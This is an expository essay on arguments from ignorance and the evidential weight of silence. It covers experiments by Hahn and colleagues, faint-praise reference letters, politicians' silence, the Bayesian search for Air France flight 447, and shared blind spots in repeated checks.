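Hahn and colleagues tested whether people are sensitive to closure in the second experiment of their 2005 paper, with 72 Cardiff undergraduates. They used four topics: whether a book was on the library shelf, given the electronic catalogue; whether a routine hospital procedure had taken place, given the medical notes; whether a secret treaty existed, given newspaper archives; and whether a train stopped at a station, given the timetable. Each topic came in four forms. For the treaty they were:

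| Form | Argument |
|---|---|
| Positive | An article reports that the treaty exists, so it exists. |
| Denial | An article reports that the treaty does not exist, so it does not. |
| Negative | No article reports that the treaty exists, so it does not. |
| Double negative | No article reports that the treaty does not exist, so it exists. |

The double negative has the same structure as the ghost argument. Because reading all four forms of one topic was confusing, each participant saw only one form per topic, so 18 people rated each argument.

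The positive form always received higher ratings than either the negative or the double negative. The double negative averaged 3.36 on a scale from 0 to 10. Hahn and colleagues report that this is significantly above 0, but that is weak evidence that people find the form respectable, since no rating could be below 0. The library topic is better evidence that they sometimes do, because there the double negative averaged 6.16 and the negative form 4.0. The two did not differ significantly for the treaty, and the negative form was rated higher for the hospital and the train.

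Hahn and colleagues attribute the differences between topics to differing closure, but they did not measure how complete participants thought each record was. A more specific explanation fits all four topics, though it was devised after the results were known. Each record captures one state of affairs better than the other. A timetable lists only the stations where a train stops, so a missing entry means the train doesn't stop there. Nurses likewise write down what they did and rarely what they didn't do. A library catalogue, by contrast, often flags books that are out on loan, so a missing flag suggests that the book is on the shelf. Newspapers are unlikely to mention a secret treaty one way or the other.

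If this is right, the double negative is not a special kind of inference. "Not on the shelf" is another way of saying "on loan", and libraries record loans. Hinton makes the same point with students who have had no email from their teacher. They might argue that there is no evidence that their class is not going ahead, so it is going ahead. This resembles the ghost argument, but the students are relying on teachers to announce cancellations, and theirs has not announced one.

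The experiment can't settle the matter, because it had 18 people per cell and its library result is significant only at the 5% level. A better version would ask participants how often the record shows each state of affairs and predict their ratings from the answers.

### News that would have reached you

People treat other people as records too. Someone who hears a rumour that a former president has died may conclude that it is false, because she would have heard about it on the news. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg gives five conditions for such reasoning to be reliable: she relies on a source, the source reliably finds out and reports such things, it has had enough time to do so, it has not reported the event, and she is in a position to notice a report if one came. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, develop his account around the idea of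 *epistemic coverage*.

If she has been on a mountain without a phone for a week, she fails the last condition, and her not having heard of the president's death is no evidence that the president is alive. If the president died ten minutes ago, the time condition fails.

Pedersen and Kallestrup say a person has good coverage of an area when, for most claims in it, her source gives her evidence for the claim if and only if the claim is true. They conclude that where coverage is good, lacking evidence strong enough to justify belief in a claim is itself strong enough evidence to justify disbelief. This seems to contradict the motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." News coverage can fail through false alarms, as when *Der Spiegel* published an obituary of the elder George Bush on its website on December 30, 2012, nearly six years before he died. It can also fail through misses,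 such as a death that no editor picks up.

Pedersen and Kallestrup also agree with the philosopher Axel Gelfert that news often passes through several hands between the people who discover it and the people who rely on it. A local reporter tells a global agency, which tells a national one, which tells the newspaper. Suppose each of these three steps passes on 90% of a certain kind of story. The newspaper then prints only about 73% of them, even though each step is fairly reliable. Goldberg's conditions are for beliefs reliable enough to count as knowledge, and the newspaper's reader doesn't meet that standard. But not having seen the story still cuts the odds that it is true to about a quarter of what they were.

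### Who has to prove that there are no ghosts?

"Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" still sounds like a mistake. Many philosophers say the mistake is about the *burden of proof*, the duty to give reasons for what one claims. The believer in ghosts made the claim, so he should support it, but he tells his opponent to refute it instead. Hahn and colleagues count Copi and Cohen among those who restrict the argument from ignorance to illegitimate shifts of the burden of proof.

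The pragma-dialectical school of Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, which treats fallacies as breaches of the rules of reasonable discussion, takes a stricter view. Wagemans compares it with Walton's in *Conceptualizing fallacies* (2002). Under the school's rules, somebody who fails to defend a claim must withdraw it. The arguer from ignorance instead takes the failure as proof of the opposite claim, which van Eemeren and Grootendorst call "absolutizing the failure of a defense". He makes a claim of his own without accepting the burden of proving it, and he overlooks that a discussion may end with neither claim established.

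Hinton thinks only Locke's version of the argument shifts the burden of proof, and his test for the modern version puts him closer to the Bayesians.

Hahn and colleagues reply that talk of shifting the burden labels the weakness without explaining it. The believer did offer a reason, which is that nobody has disproved ghosts. Accusing him of offering none assumes that this reason is bad. But the missing refusal at the picnic and the missing loan flag in the catalogue can both be good reasons, so we still need an explanation of why the missing disproof of ghosts isn't. Hahn and colleagues add that rules of discussion can't explain why some arguments from ignorance are stronger than others within the same kind of discussion.

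Their own explanation is that our tests for ghosts have little sensitivity and that ghosts were improbable to begin with. Suppose everyone owned a detector that never missed a ghost. If there were no ghosts, the detectors would stay quiet everywhere, and somebody would soon have a convincing disproof. In that world, the lack of a disproof would be an excellent reason to believe in ghosts. We have no such detector, so we would lack a disproof whether or not ghosts exist. Suppose the chance that somebody would have produced a disproof by now is 1% if ghosts don't exist and zero if they do. The lack of a disproof then multiplies the odds of ghosts by 1/0.99, which raises a probability of one in a thousand to about 1.01 in a thousand.

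The low prior explains why we don't believe the conclusion, but not why the argument is weak. Even someone who began by thinking ghosts were as likely as not to exist would end up only about 50.3% confident that they do.

Hahn and colleagues therefore have the stronger case on the ghost argument. The pragma-dialecticians are right that people forget the neutral position, and a likelihood ratio of 1 captures the same idea because it leaves your belief unchanged. But under their rule, good negative evidence counts for too little. When an attempt to refute a scientific hypothesis fails, they allow the conclusion that nobody has shown it to be false, but not that it is true. After a large, careful trial that found no side effects, a doctor can justifiably say that the drug is probably safe, and say how probable that is.

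The burden of proof does matter once somebody has to act. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation*, point out that courts must reach practical decisions, whereas people in a discussion often want only to make a claim more or less credible. A decision needs a threshold, such as "beyond reasonable doubt", and a rule for what happens if nobody reaches it. Walton and Macagno (2010), in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*, answer that ordinary arguments have the same structure. In their example, taken from the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, A wants M to invest in his property and B is against it. M will invest only if he learns that the property is profitable, so A loses if nobody offers any arguments.

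This is a fair description of many everyday arguments, and it fits Hahn and Oaksford's distinction well, because M is deciding what to do with his money. Under the rule, A loses if M stays in doubt. But how much M should doubt after hearing that nobody has found a problem with the property depends on whether anybody looked.

The McCarthy hearings show why it helps to keep these questions apart. Some people were accused of being communists because nothing in the files disproved it. According to Wagemans, Walton condemns this both because there was no real evidence and because the accusation had serious consequences for the accused. The first reason concerns the record. Investigators' files collect grounds for suspicion and seldom contain proof that someone is *not* a communist, so such proof is almost as likely to be missing from anybody else's file as from a communist's. The second is a reason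 to demand a high probability before ruining someone's career, and it would still apply if the files were perfect.

*There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* objects that closure can't fully explain what makes arguments from ignorance good, since some are good even where closure need not hold. The obvious candidate is the presumption of innocence, the exception Copi allowed. But in Tuzet's terms, the presumption concerns what a court must treat as true, not what is true.

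### When neither side has an argument

Wagemans opens with a medieval-style proof that God exists because nobody has proven that he doesn't, and pairs it with the reverse, that God does not exist because nobody has proven that he does. The two have the same form, so logic gives no reason to prefer one, and the question is whether probability does.

Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, show when a failure to find a good argument for a claim should lower its probability. Their model adds an unknown quantity, the number of good arguments for the claim that exist, whether or not anyone has found them. It has four conditions:

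- The reasoner is unsure how many good arguments there are.
- The more there are, the more probable the claim is.
- The more there are, the less likely she is to have found none.
- If she knew the number, her failure to find any would tell her nothing further about the claim.

Suppose she thinks it equally likely that there are two good arguments for the claim or none. The claim has a probability of 0.8 if there are two and 0.2 if there are none, so she starts by giving it a probability of 0.5. If two exist, a serious search would miss both with probability 0.4. After such a search finds neither, the probability that no good argument exists rises to 0.71, and the probability of the claim falls to 0.37. If she had barely looked, and would have missed both arguments with probability 0.95, the probability of the claim would fall only to 0.49.

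Eva and Hartmann point out that if a person has also found no good argument against the claim, the same reasoning raises its probability again. The two effects cancel exactly if the numbers match and the two failures are independent once we know whether the claim is true. To avoid this problem, Eva and Hartmann confine the argument to cases where a person has beliefs about possible arguments on only one side. They find some support in the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, who held that the usual "proof" that green goblins don't exist is just that there is no good reason to think they do.

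This concedes more than they need to. A person can consider both failures and still favour one side, because one failure may be more surprising than the other. People have spent a great many nights in supposedly haunted houses, so if ghosts existed, there is some chance that good evidence of them would have turned up by now. If that chance is one half, the lack of such evidence halves the odds that ghosts exist. If ghosts don't exist, the chance that someone would have disproved them by now is much smaller. If it is 1%, the lack of a disproof raises the odds by only about 1%.

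## A reference letter that leaves out the main point

Readers don't expect a timetable to leave out a station on purpose, but the writer of a recommendation letter chooses what to omit. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice imagined a teacher writing on behalf of a pupil who has applied for a job in philosophy. The teacher writes only that Mr. X's English is excellent and that he has come to tutorials regularly.

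Grice works out by elimination what the reader should conclude. The teacher isn't refusing to help, or he wouldn't have written at all. He knows how good Mr. X is, since Mr. X is his pupil, and he knows the reader wants to hear about philosophy. So he must want to convey something he is reluctant to write down, which is that Mr. X is no good at philosophy.

In the version by Harris and colleagues, James applies to study mathematics at university and his maths teacher writes only that he is punctual and polite. This is known as being "damned by faint praise". For a Bayesian, learning that James is punctual cannot by itself count against him if good candidates are more often punctual than bad ones. But the reader also learns that his teacher did not mention his maths, and this omission is an unspoken argument from ignorance. It fits the three-valued model of evidence used for the treaty archive,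 where h is now the claim that James is good at maths and n means that the letter has nothing about his maths.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that if James is good at maths, his teacher would say so with probability 0.9 and leave maths out with probability 0.1. If he is weak, the teacher would praise his maths anyway with probability 0.05, admit the weakness with probability 0.15 and leave maths out with probability 0.8. The omission then multiplies the odds that James is good at maths by 0.1/0.8, or 0.125. If the mention of his punctuality multiplies them by 1.2, a reader who began with a probability of 0.6 that he is good at maths ends at about 0.18.

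Now suppose the same letter comes from a tutor who hardly knows James, and who would leave out his maths with probability 0.9 if he is good at it and 0.95 if he is weak. The omission multiplies the odds that he is good by only about 0.95. The mention of his punctuality outweighs this, so the reader's probability that he is good at maths rises from 0.6 to 0.63.

Faint praise therefore does damage only if P(n | h) < P(n | not h), that is, if silence is more likely when James is weak than when he is able. This holds for a referee who knows about James's maths, wants to help him and won't lie. A referee who prefers to find fault would have mentioned a weakness, so his silence gives no reason to think James is weak. And if the referee has already praised James's maths, nothing important is missing, so adding that he is punctual can't hurt. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013), in *James is polite and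 punctual (and useless)*, present this as a general framework for when faint praise should do damage.

The Bayesian account assumes less than Grice's. For Grice, the teacher conveys his opinion only if he expects the reader to be able to work it out. On the Bayesian account, the omission is evidence of his opinion whether or not he expects that. A teacher who leaves out the main point because he won't lie, and who hopes nobody will notice, gives the reader just as much evidence as one who means the omission as a hint.

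### Ninety-five students read about James

To test this, Harris and colleagues gave 95 Cardiff undergraduates the university application of a fictional student, James Driver, with his exam grades from age 16. The students rated from 0 to 100 whether Newcastle University should accept him to study mathematics, then read a reference and rated him again.

The first group read only a weak argument from the teacher who had taught James maths for his final school exams. The teacher wrote that James was "punctual, and always did his best to look smart". The second group read the same words from a personal tutor who met him once a term. The third group read a strong argument from the maths teacher, that James was sharp and clever, followed by the weak one.

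The weak argument lowered the ratings only when the maths teacher gave it alone. The fall was statistically reliable but small, less than 8 points from an average of about 58. The argument made no reliable difference when it came from the tutor, and it raised the ratings when it followed the strong argument, even though they already averaged 77.5 and had less room to rise. That last result is hard to explain if people simply average the arguments they hear, because averaging would lower James's rating when "punctual" follows "sharp and clever".

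The difference between teacher and tutor is less certain. It was significant on a one-sided test (p < .04), but a two-sided test would give a p of about .07. The tutor's letter may also have caused a fall too small to detect with 31 readers.

The students also estimated how likely the referee was to praise James's maths, criticise it or not mention it, both if James was a good mathematician and if he wasn't. Of the 62 who had read only the weak argument and gave estimates, four gave numbers that did not predict a faint-praise effect, and none of the four showed one. This agrees with the theory, but four people is a very small sample. The other 58 must include at least 26 of the tutor's readers, whose ratings as a group did not reliably fall, so giving estimates that predicted the effect did not guarantee that a student would mark James down.

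A more demanding test used the estimates to predict each student's final rating. The predicted and observed ratings correlated at r = .43, so the predictions account for about 18% of the variation between students. Harris and colleagues call the correlation strong. It is respectable for a model that has no adjustable parameters and has to predict individual answers, which are much noisier than averages. They offer it only as an indication, because the estimates concerned whether James was a good mathematician and the ratings concerned whether he should get a place. Some of the correlation may also come from the students' initial ratings, since a student who rated James highly before reading the letter probably rated him fairly highly afterwards, whatever she made of the omission.

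### When people expect the best evidence

In 2002, McKenzie, Lee and Chen had already proposed another explanation for arguments that backfire. They suggested that people measure a case against a minimum acceptable strength, and that a case below the minimum counts against the side making it. Harris and colleagues prefer their own account because it doesn't need this extra standard. But both accounts explain why James's rating fell, so choosing between them requires a different kind of experiment.

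Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, devised a game with sticks. A contestant sees five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, and shows one of them to a judge. The contestant wins if the judge decides that the five are longer than 5 inches on average. Suppose each stick is equally likely to be any whole number of inches long, and he shows a 6-inch stick. If the judge thinks he picked it at random, the judge should put the chance that the average is above 5 inches at about 54%. If the judge thinks he picked his longest, the chance drops to about 3%, because none of the others can be longer than 6 inches.

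The 723 participants first said which stick they would expect a contestant to show from a sample set, then acted as judges. (Some judged a contestant who wanted the average to be short, with everything reversed.) About two-thirds expected the contestant to show his strongest stick. When they saw a stick that only just favoured him, they rated his case at 34.7 on average, where 50 is neutral, so the evidence counted against him. The others' average rating was 50.1.

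An inference from the missing longer stick explains this split, whereas a minimum standard shared by everybody would not produce it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Barnett and colleagues did not assign people's expectations, and those who expected weaker sticks may also have differed in attention or motivation. Their model also fits the ratings only slightly better than the minimum-standard model, and the difference is within the margin of error.

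The people who expected the longest stick also drew a much weaker conclusion than the 3% that would follow if they were certain of that expectation. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found something similar in a game where senders choose whether to disclose private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what the senders withheld, at least without repeated feedback.

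### A politician who ignores a question

Harris and colleagues had the students supply the probabilities of silence, and they say that getting such probabilities is a practical problem for their approach. In *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023) try to explain where a listener gets them. Their typical case is a person accused of having an affair who says nothing. An innocent person could honestly deny it, but a guilty one would have to lie to do so, so his silence suggests guilt.

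Young and colleagues turn this into a Bayesian network, a set of variables with rules for how each depends on others. An expert source believes the truth about the claim, and a source without expertise has no belief about it. A source's bias has a direction, for or against the claim, and an intensity, which is how far he puts that preference above honesty. "Accuracy constraints" measure how much his accuracy matters in the situation, because he has a conscience or could be punished or lose people's trust.

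A source with little bias says what he believes, or nothing if he has no belief. One who strongly wants people to accept the claim behaves like this:

| What he believes | If lying is costly | If lying is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | Says it is true | Says it is true |
| The claim is false | Says nothing | Says it is true |
| Nothing either way | Says nothing | Says it is true |

Let x be the probability that the source is an expert, b that his bias is strong, d that it favours the claim, and c that lying is costly. These rules then give

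P(silent | claim true) = x × b × (1 − d) × c + (1 − x) × (b × c + 1 − b)

P(silent | claim false) = x × b × d × c + (1 − x) × (b × c + 1 − b)

The second half of both lines is the same. It represents the silence of people who know nothing, which only dilutes the inference. The first half represents the silence of experts who know the truth and don't like it. If all four probabilities are 0.8, silence lowers the probability of the claim from 0.5 to about 0.32. If the chance that he is an expert is only 0.2, it falls only to 0.47. If he probably is an expert but would probably lose little by lying, with c at 0.2, it falls to 0.36.

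In their first study, 325 British participants read eight short dialogues about a government's tax reforms. In each, Bob tells Alice that a politician ignored a question about the reforms, and participants rated what Alice should now believe. The politician was either the finance minister or a very junior member of parliament from outside the finance department. The question came either in Parliament, where participants knew that lying was illegal, or from a journalist in the street. The politician was asked either whether the reforms had improved the nation's wealth, and would want to say yes, or whether they had worsened its debt, and would want to say no.

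Another 49 people, who never saw the dialogues, supplied the probabilities for the network. They put the chance that the minister would know at 72% and the chance that the junior member would at 45%. With their average answers, the formula above lowers the probability that the reforms worked from 46% to roughly 38% when the minister ignores the question about wealth in Parliament, and to 45% when the junior member ignores it in the street. The effects Young and colleagues were trying to predict were therefore mostly modest.

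As predicted, silence counted against what the politician wanted people to believe, and it counted more strongly when he was the minister and when he was in Parliament. The network was not adjusted to fit participants' ratings, but its predictions accounted for about 98% of the variance in the mean ratings across the eight conditions.

That is impressive, but eight means are much easier to predict than 325 people. Four of the means lie on one side of the starting belief and four on the other, so a model that gets the direction and rough size right will score well. The 98% can't be compared with the 18% for individual students reading about James. Young and colleagues also found no significant difference between the predicted and observed patterns, but that is itself a null result, and with only 49 people behind the predictions, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

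They had run their second study earlier, and its results were less tidy. In it, someone asks Keith whether his colleague Carl has done something wrong at work, such as embezzling money or faking illness to go on holiday, and Keith says nothing. They varied whether Keith was Carl's close friend or his enemy, whether he worked with Carl every day or rarely saw him, and whether the question came at an official enquiry or a company party.

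As the network predicts, Keith's silence made Carl look guilty when Keith was his friend, more so if they worked together and if the question came at the enquiry. Carl looked less guilty when Keith was his enemy, which the network also predicts. But the network predicts that an enemy's silence helps Carl most when Keith knows him well and has to answer at an enquiry, and in fact that silence helped more when Keith rarely saw him and when the question came at the party.

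A programming fault dropped participants from this study at random points, leaving 939 ratings from 185 people instead of 1,696 from 212. Random losses make the averages less precise but shouldn't bias them, so the fault is unlikely to explain the mismatch. Young and colleagues suggest that participants thought Keith might be keeping quiet out of loyalty, or fear of what colleagues do to informers, even though he disliked Carl. However, the researchers have not found a version of the network that includes loyalty and reproduces the ratings. Participants may also have thought that an enemy with a chance to gossip at a party would take it, so his silence there meant he had nothing to tell. This could explain the ratings for the party, but not the extra weight participants gave to an enemy who rarely saw Carl.

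### Which silences are informative

A source's silence is good evidence against a claim if the source would know whether it was true, would want to make the claim if it was, and would not make it if it was false. James's maths teacher meets all three conditions, while his tutor fails the first. Carl's friend fails the second because he would rather not report Carl, so his silence counts for the accusation, not against it. A politician who lies freely fails the third. He will claim success whether or not the reforms worked, so he will seldom be silent, and his claim is weak evidence. The same conditions apply to an AI system that reports on its own work and mentions no problems.

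A source may keep quiet for reasons other than loyalty. Young and colleagues mention legal proceedings that prevent someone from commenting, and Grice notes that a speaker can openly decline to cooperate by saying that his lips are sealed. The reader has to know about such a reason to allow for it. If James's school forbids its teachers to comment on academic ability, every reference from the school will leave out the main point, for good and bad mathematicians alike. An admissions tutor who doesn't know the rule will mark James down for the omission, making the same mistake as someone who sees clean snow and concludes there are no bears, not knowing that a friend has been covering up the tracks.

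## The search for Air France flight 447

Each flight recorder on an airliner carries a beacon that sends out an acoustic signal when it touches water. If searchers tow a hydrophone over a stretch of ocean floor and hear nothing, they have a good argument from ignorance for looking somewhere else. In June 2009 two ships searched part of the Atlantic this way for Air France flight 447. The searchers heard nothing, although one ship towed its hydrophone within about two kilometres of the wreck, and it took almost two years to find the aircraft.

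Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, describe how they made the probability map that guided the successful search. The aircraft disappeared in stormy weather on June 1, 2009, while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. It had been sending automatic satellite messages, including its position every ten minutes. The last position came at 02:10:34 UTC, and no message arrived after 02:14:26. The BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, inferred from that silence that the aircraft had crashed within 40 nautical miles (74 km) of its last known position.

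| When | Search | Where |
|---|---|---|
| June 1–6, 2009 | Aircraft and ships look for debris and find the first on the sixth day | Ocean surface |
| June 10 to July 10, 2009 | Two ships listen for the beacons | Along the planned flight path |
| August 2009 | Sonar | South of the last known position, where the ships had not listened |
| April–May 2010 | Sonar | A rectangle to the north and west, then beyond it |
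| 2011 | Sonar finds the wreck on April 3, after a week | Near the centre of the circle |

### From a map to a better map

Bayesian search theory assigns a probability to each place a lost object might be. Analysts had already used it to look for the American submarine *Scorpion* and the steamship *Central America*, and the US Coast Guard uses it to plan searches.

Stone and colleagues built their prior map by taking a weighted average of three maps of the circle. The first, with a weight of 0.35, spread the probability evenly. The second, also with 0.35, drew on nine earlier accidents in which pilots lost control at cruising altitude, all of which ended within 20 nautical miles of where the trouble began. The third, with 0.3, came from running the winds and currents backwards from where ships had picked up bodies. It got less weight because nobody knew the currents well. The analysts represented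 the result with 75,000 points, each a possible location of the wreck.

Next they estimated the sensitivity s of each search at every point, that is, its chance of finding a wreck that lay there. If the search finds nothing, each point keeps a share 1 − s of its probability, and dividing by the new total makes the probabilities add up to 1 again:

new probability of a point = old probability × (1 − s) / sum of (old probability × (1 − s)) over all points

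Suppose a wreck lies in a central area with probability 0.6 or in an outer area with probability 0.4. Searchers cover the central area with an instrument that has a 0.9 probability of detecting a wreck there, and find nothing. Before the search, the probability that the wreck was in the central area and would be missed was 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and the probability that it was in the outer area was 0.4. Dividing both by their sum, 0.46, gives updated probabilities of 0.13 for the central area and 0.87 for the outer area. If the instrument's probability of detection had been only 0.2, the central area would still be more likely, at 0.48/0.88 = 0.55.

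Suppose they then search the outer area, also with a sensitivity of 0.9, and again find nothing. The areas are left with 0.06 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.6 and 0.4, the original probabilities. A drug may turn out to have no toxic effect, but a missing aircraft must be somewhere, so null results can only shift probability from one place to another. Two searches this sensitive had only a 10% chance of both failing, so the searchers should wonder whether one search was less sensitive than they thought.

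The thoroughness of a whole search is its average sensitivity across the map, with each place weighted by the probability that the wreckage is there. Searching only the central area in the example has a thoroughness of 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. Because sensitivity can vary from place to place, the most probable place is not always the best one to search next. The team's earlier account, *Search Analysis for the Underwater Wreckage of Air France Flight 447* (2011), gives the sonar a sensitivity of 0.9 over most of the sea floor but 0.1 on some steep ridges. Searching a ridge with a probability of 0.5 would therefore have a 5% chance of finding the wreckage, while searching a plain with a probability of 0.3 would have a 27% chance.

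The same account puts the thoroughness of the acoustic search at 0.41, rising to 0.45 with the sonar search of 2009 and to 0.58 with that of 2010. Even on these estimates, the three searches together had a 42% chance of missing the wreck. The acoustic search looks more thorough when measured by area. The BEA's *Sea Search Operations* (2012) reports that in 31 days of listening the searchers explored about 22,000 square kilometres, or 76% of the planned zone. The BEA graded this coverage by how well each instrument could detect sound at each depth, but it assumed that the beacons were working.

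Being too sure of where to look can waste a search as easily as overrating the instruments can. Oceanographers who had studied the drift of the debris recommended the rectangle that the teams searched in 2010, and described it as a 95% confidence zone. If that figure is taken as a probability, an unsuccessful search of the whole rectangle with a sensitivity of 0.9 would still leave a 0.66 probability that the wreck was inside it. Stone and colleagues think that a Bayesian plan for 2010 could have found the wreck up to a year earlier. That is plausible, but would have depended on what the planners assumed about the beacons.

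### Two silent beacons

Stone and colleagues estimated that a hydrophone passing within a lateral distance of 1,730 metres of a working beacon would detect it with a probability of at least 0.9. They used 0.9 rather than a higher figure because manufacturers' and operators' estimates had tended to be optimistic in past searches.

The analysts also put the chance that a single beacon had survived the crash at 0.8. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, both worked with probability 0.64 and exactly one with probability 0.32, so the chance of hearing at least one was 0.64 × 0.99 + 0.32 × 0.9, or 0.92. If they were so close together that they survived or failed as a pair, the chance was 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. The analysts gave the independent case a weight of one quarter and the paired case three quarters, for an overall detection probability of 0.77. Any location that had been within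 the hydrophone's range therefore kept 23% of its probability.

With the same weights, the chance that both beacons had failed is 0.16. The 2014 paper says that the 0.8 used to calculate this rests on survival data from earlier crashes. But Stone (2011), in *In Search of Air France Flight 447*, writes that data from past crashes had shown a double failure to be very unlikely, and that the team allowed for one "in spite of this evidence". The 0.8 therefore looks more like a judgement than a measurement.

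The analysts still had doubts, so they drew another map that assumed both beacons had failed and therefore left out the acoustic search. Relative to a place where nobody had listened, a place within range of one pass became about 4.3 times as probable as on the main map, because it kept all of its probability instead of 23%. The wreck was in a high-probability part of this second map, though not only because of the changed assumption. Stone notes that the area near the centre was highly probable on both maps, as one would expect after nine accidents that had all ended close to where they began.

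Because the BEA received two maps, it had to decide how much to believe each. Stone (2014) says in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* that it would have been better to calculate the location of the wreck and the state of the beacons together. To see how this works in the two-area example, suppose there is a 0.2 probability that both beacons are dead, and otherwise both work. Searchers listen over the central area, with a sensitivity of 0.9 if the beacons work. They then search the outer area by sonar, which needs no beacons and also has a sensitivity of 0.9.

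| Wreck and beacons | Before | After listening | After the sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central, dead | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Central, working | 0.48 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Outer, dead | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| Outer, working | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.032 |
| Total | 1 | 0.568 | 0.208 |

When the figures are divided by their totals, the probability that the beacons are dead rises from 0.2 to 0.35 after the listening and to 0.62 after the sonar. The probability that the wreck is in the central area falls from 0.6 to 0.30 after the listening, then rises to 0.81 after the sonar. Failing to find the wreck elsewhere is therefore a reason to search the central area again and to doubt the first search of it.

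The real sonar searches covered much less of the map. According to the team's 2011 account, if both beacons were dead, the remaining searches had a 0.29 chance of finding the wreck and so a 0.71 chance of missing it. On the main assumptions, the chance that all the searches would miss it was 0.42. Multiplying the prior probability that both beacons had failed, 0.16, by 0.71 / 0.42 gives a probability of roughly 27% by January 2011. Nobody could have been sure of the second map, but it deserved more attention.

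The hydrophone's passes near the wreck give another reason to treat location and beacons together. The BEA calculated that it passed the wreck on June 22 and 23, about 2,350 and 2,000 metres from one of the beacons. It was some 1,700 metres above the bottom, so the horizontal distance was under 1,730 metres both times. Stone and colleagues describe multiplying a point's weight by 0.23 for each path that came within range. If these two passes counted as separate paths, the wreck's location kept only about 5% of its weight. But any beacon that had failed by June 22 was also silent on June 23. Given a 0.16 probability that both beacons had failed, the two passes should have left about 17%.

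The analysts were more cautious about the six days in which aircraft and ships had found no debris. They thought such a long failure was unlikely if the search had worked as they assumed, so they assigned a probability of 0.7 that it had been useless for some unknown reason. If q is the chance that a search working as assumed would have missed debris from a given point, they put the overall chance of missing it at 0.7 + 0.3q, which cannot fall below 0.7 however many flights are added.

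Nobody knows for certain why the beacons went unheard. The BEA recovered one of them, and it gave no signal even when connected to a fully charged battery. Stone and colleagues conclude from this that the crash damaged both. The BEA calls its examination "not conclusive" because it took place more than two years after the accident. At a seminar, BEA investigators (2012) added that chemical attack may have caused some of the damage, and that the recorder's casing may weaken the signal in some directions. The searchers did not record the raw sound, so nobody can check it for a faint signal.

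Tests on site had shown that the hydrophones worked, but nobody could test the beacons. The sonar teams had direct evidence that they would notice an airliner, because their instruments picked up objects as small as oil drums on the sea floor.

### The shared blind spot

Dead beacons are a *shared blind spot*, a cause that makes several checks miss the same fault. Suppose there is a fault, and with probability b it is one that none of the checks can see. Otherwise each check finds it with probability s, independently of the others. All n checks miss an invisible fault, and they all miss a visible one with probability (1 − s)^n, so

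P(n null results | F) = b + (1 − b)(1 − s)^n

With b = 0.05 and s = 0.3, ten checks miss the fault with probability 0.077, and fifty miss it with probability 0.05. If the checks were independent, with no blind spot, fifty would miss it with probability 0.00000002. Ignoring false alarms, fifty null results reduce a 30% probability of a fault to about 2%, and a thousand more would barely change it.

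The same problem can affect the fifty drug studies that Oaksford and Hahn's participants found much more convincing than one. If every study lasted three months and the side effect takes a year to appear, the fiftieth study is no more likely to show it than the first. Similarly, when a model writes both a program and its tests, the tests can miss errors that the model missed when writing the program.

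Testing a single check will not reveal the limit. In the example, one check finds a fault with probability 0.95 × 0.3, or 0.285. A tester who measured that figure accurately and assumed the checks were independent would expect fifty of them to miss about one fault in 20 million, but they actually miss one in 20. To estimate b, the tester has to run many checks on the same known faults and count the faults that all of them miss.

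Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, find the same limit in cryptography, where software often has to check that a large number is prime. Each run of the Rabin–Miller test detects a number that is not prime with a probability of at least 0.75. Sixty-four runs should therefore cut the miss rate to 2^−128, which a standard textbook considers acceptable. But a bit in computer memory occasionally flips, and a single flip in the wrong place could make the program accept every number as prime. They estimate the chance of this at 2.6 × 10^−13 after a month without a restart.

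Their formula for the miss rate is the one above, with that chance as b and 0.75 as s. After about 21 runs, the flipped bit is the larger danger, and the remaining 43 runs barely lower the miss rate, which stays more than 2^80 times higher than the target. Error-correcting memory solves most of the problem because it lowers b.

When b cannot be lowered, a different kind of check helps more than repeating the same one. After fifty null results in the first example, one check that detects the otherwise invisible faults with a sensitivity of 0.7 cuts the miss rate from 0.05 to 0.015. Sonar provided such a check for flight 447 once searchers used it in the right area.

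### When unanimous evidence lowers confidence

A blind spot only stops further null results from adding support, but Gunn and colleagues show that with positive evidence, more agreement can make a conclusion less probable. Their main example is a police line-up. Based on experiments with staged crimes, they assume that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also assume that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and that witnesses at a biased line-up pick the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty.

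If the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as not, one identification raises the probability of guilt to about 79%, and three unanimous ones raise it to about 94%. The probability then falls as more witnesses agree, to about 59% with ten out of ten. Ten witnesses at a fair line-up would all pick a guilty man only about once in 700 times, whereas at a biased one they would all pick the suspect about a third of the time. Ten unanimous identifications are therefore evidence of bias, and witnesses at a biased line-up are equally likely to pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

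Gunn and colleagues connect this with the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if all its judges condemned him. The Talmud gives a different reason, that a court must put off the sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. The calculation is therefore a good reason for such a rule, but not much evidence of why the court had it. It also treats the judges as independent unless the proceedings are biased, which Gunn and colleagues admit is not quite realistic.

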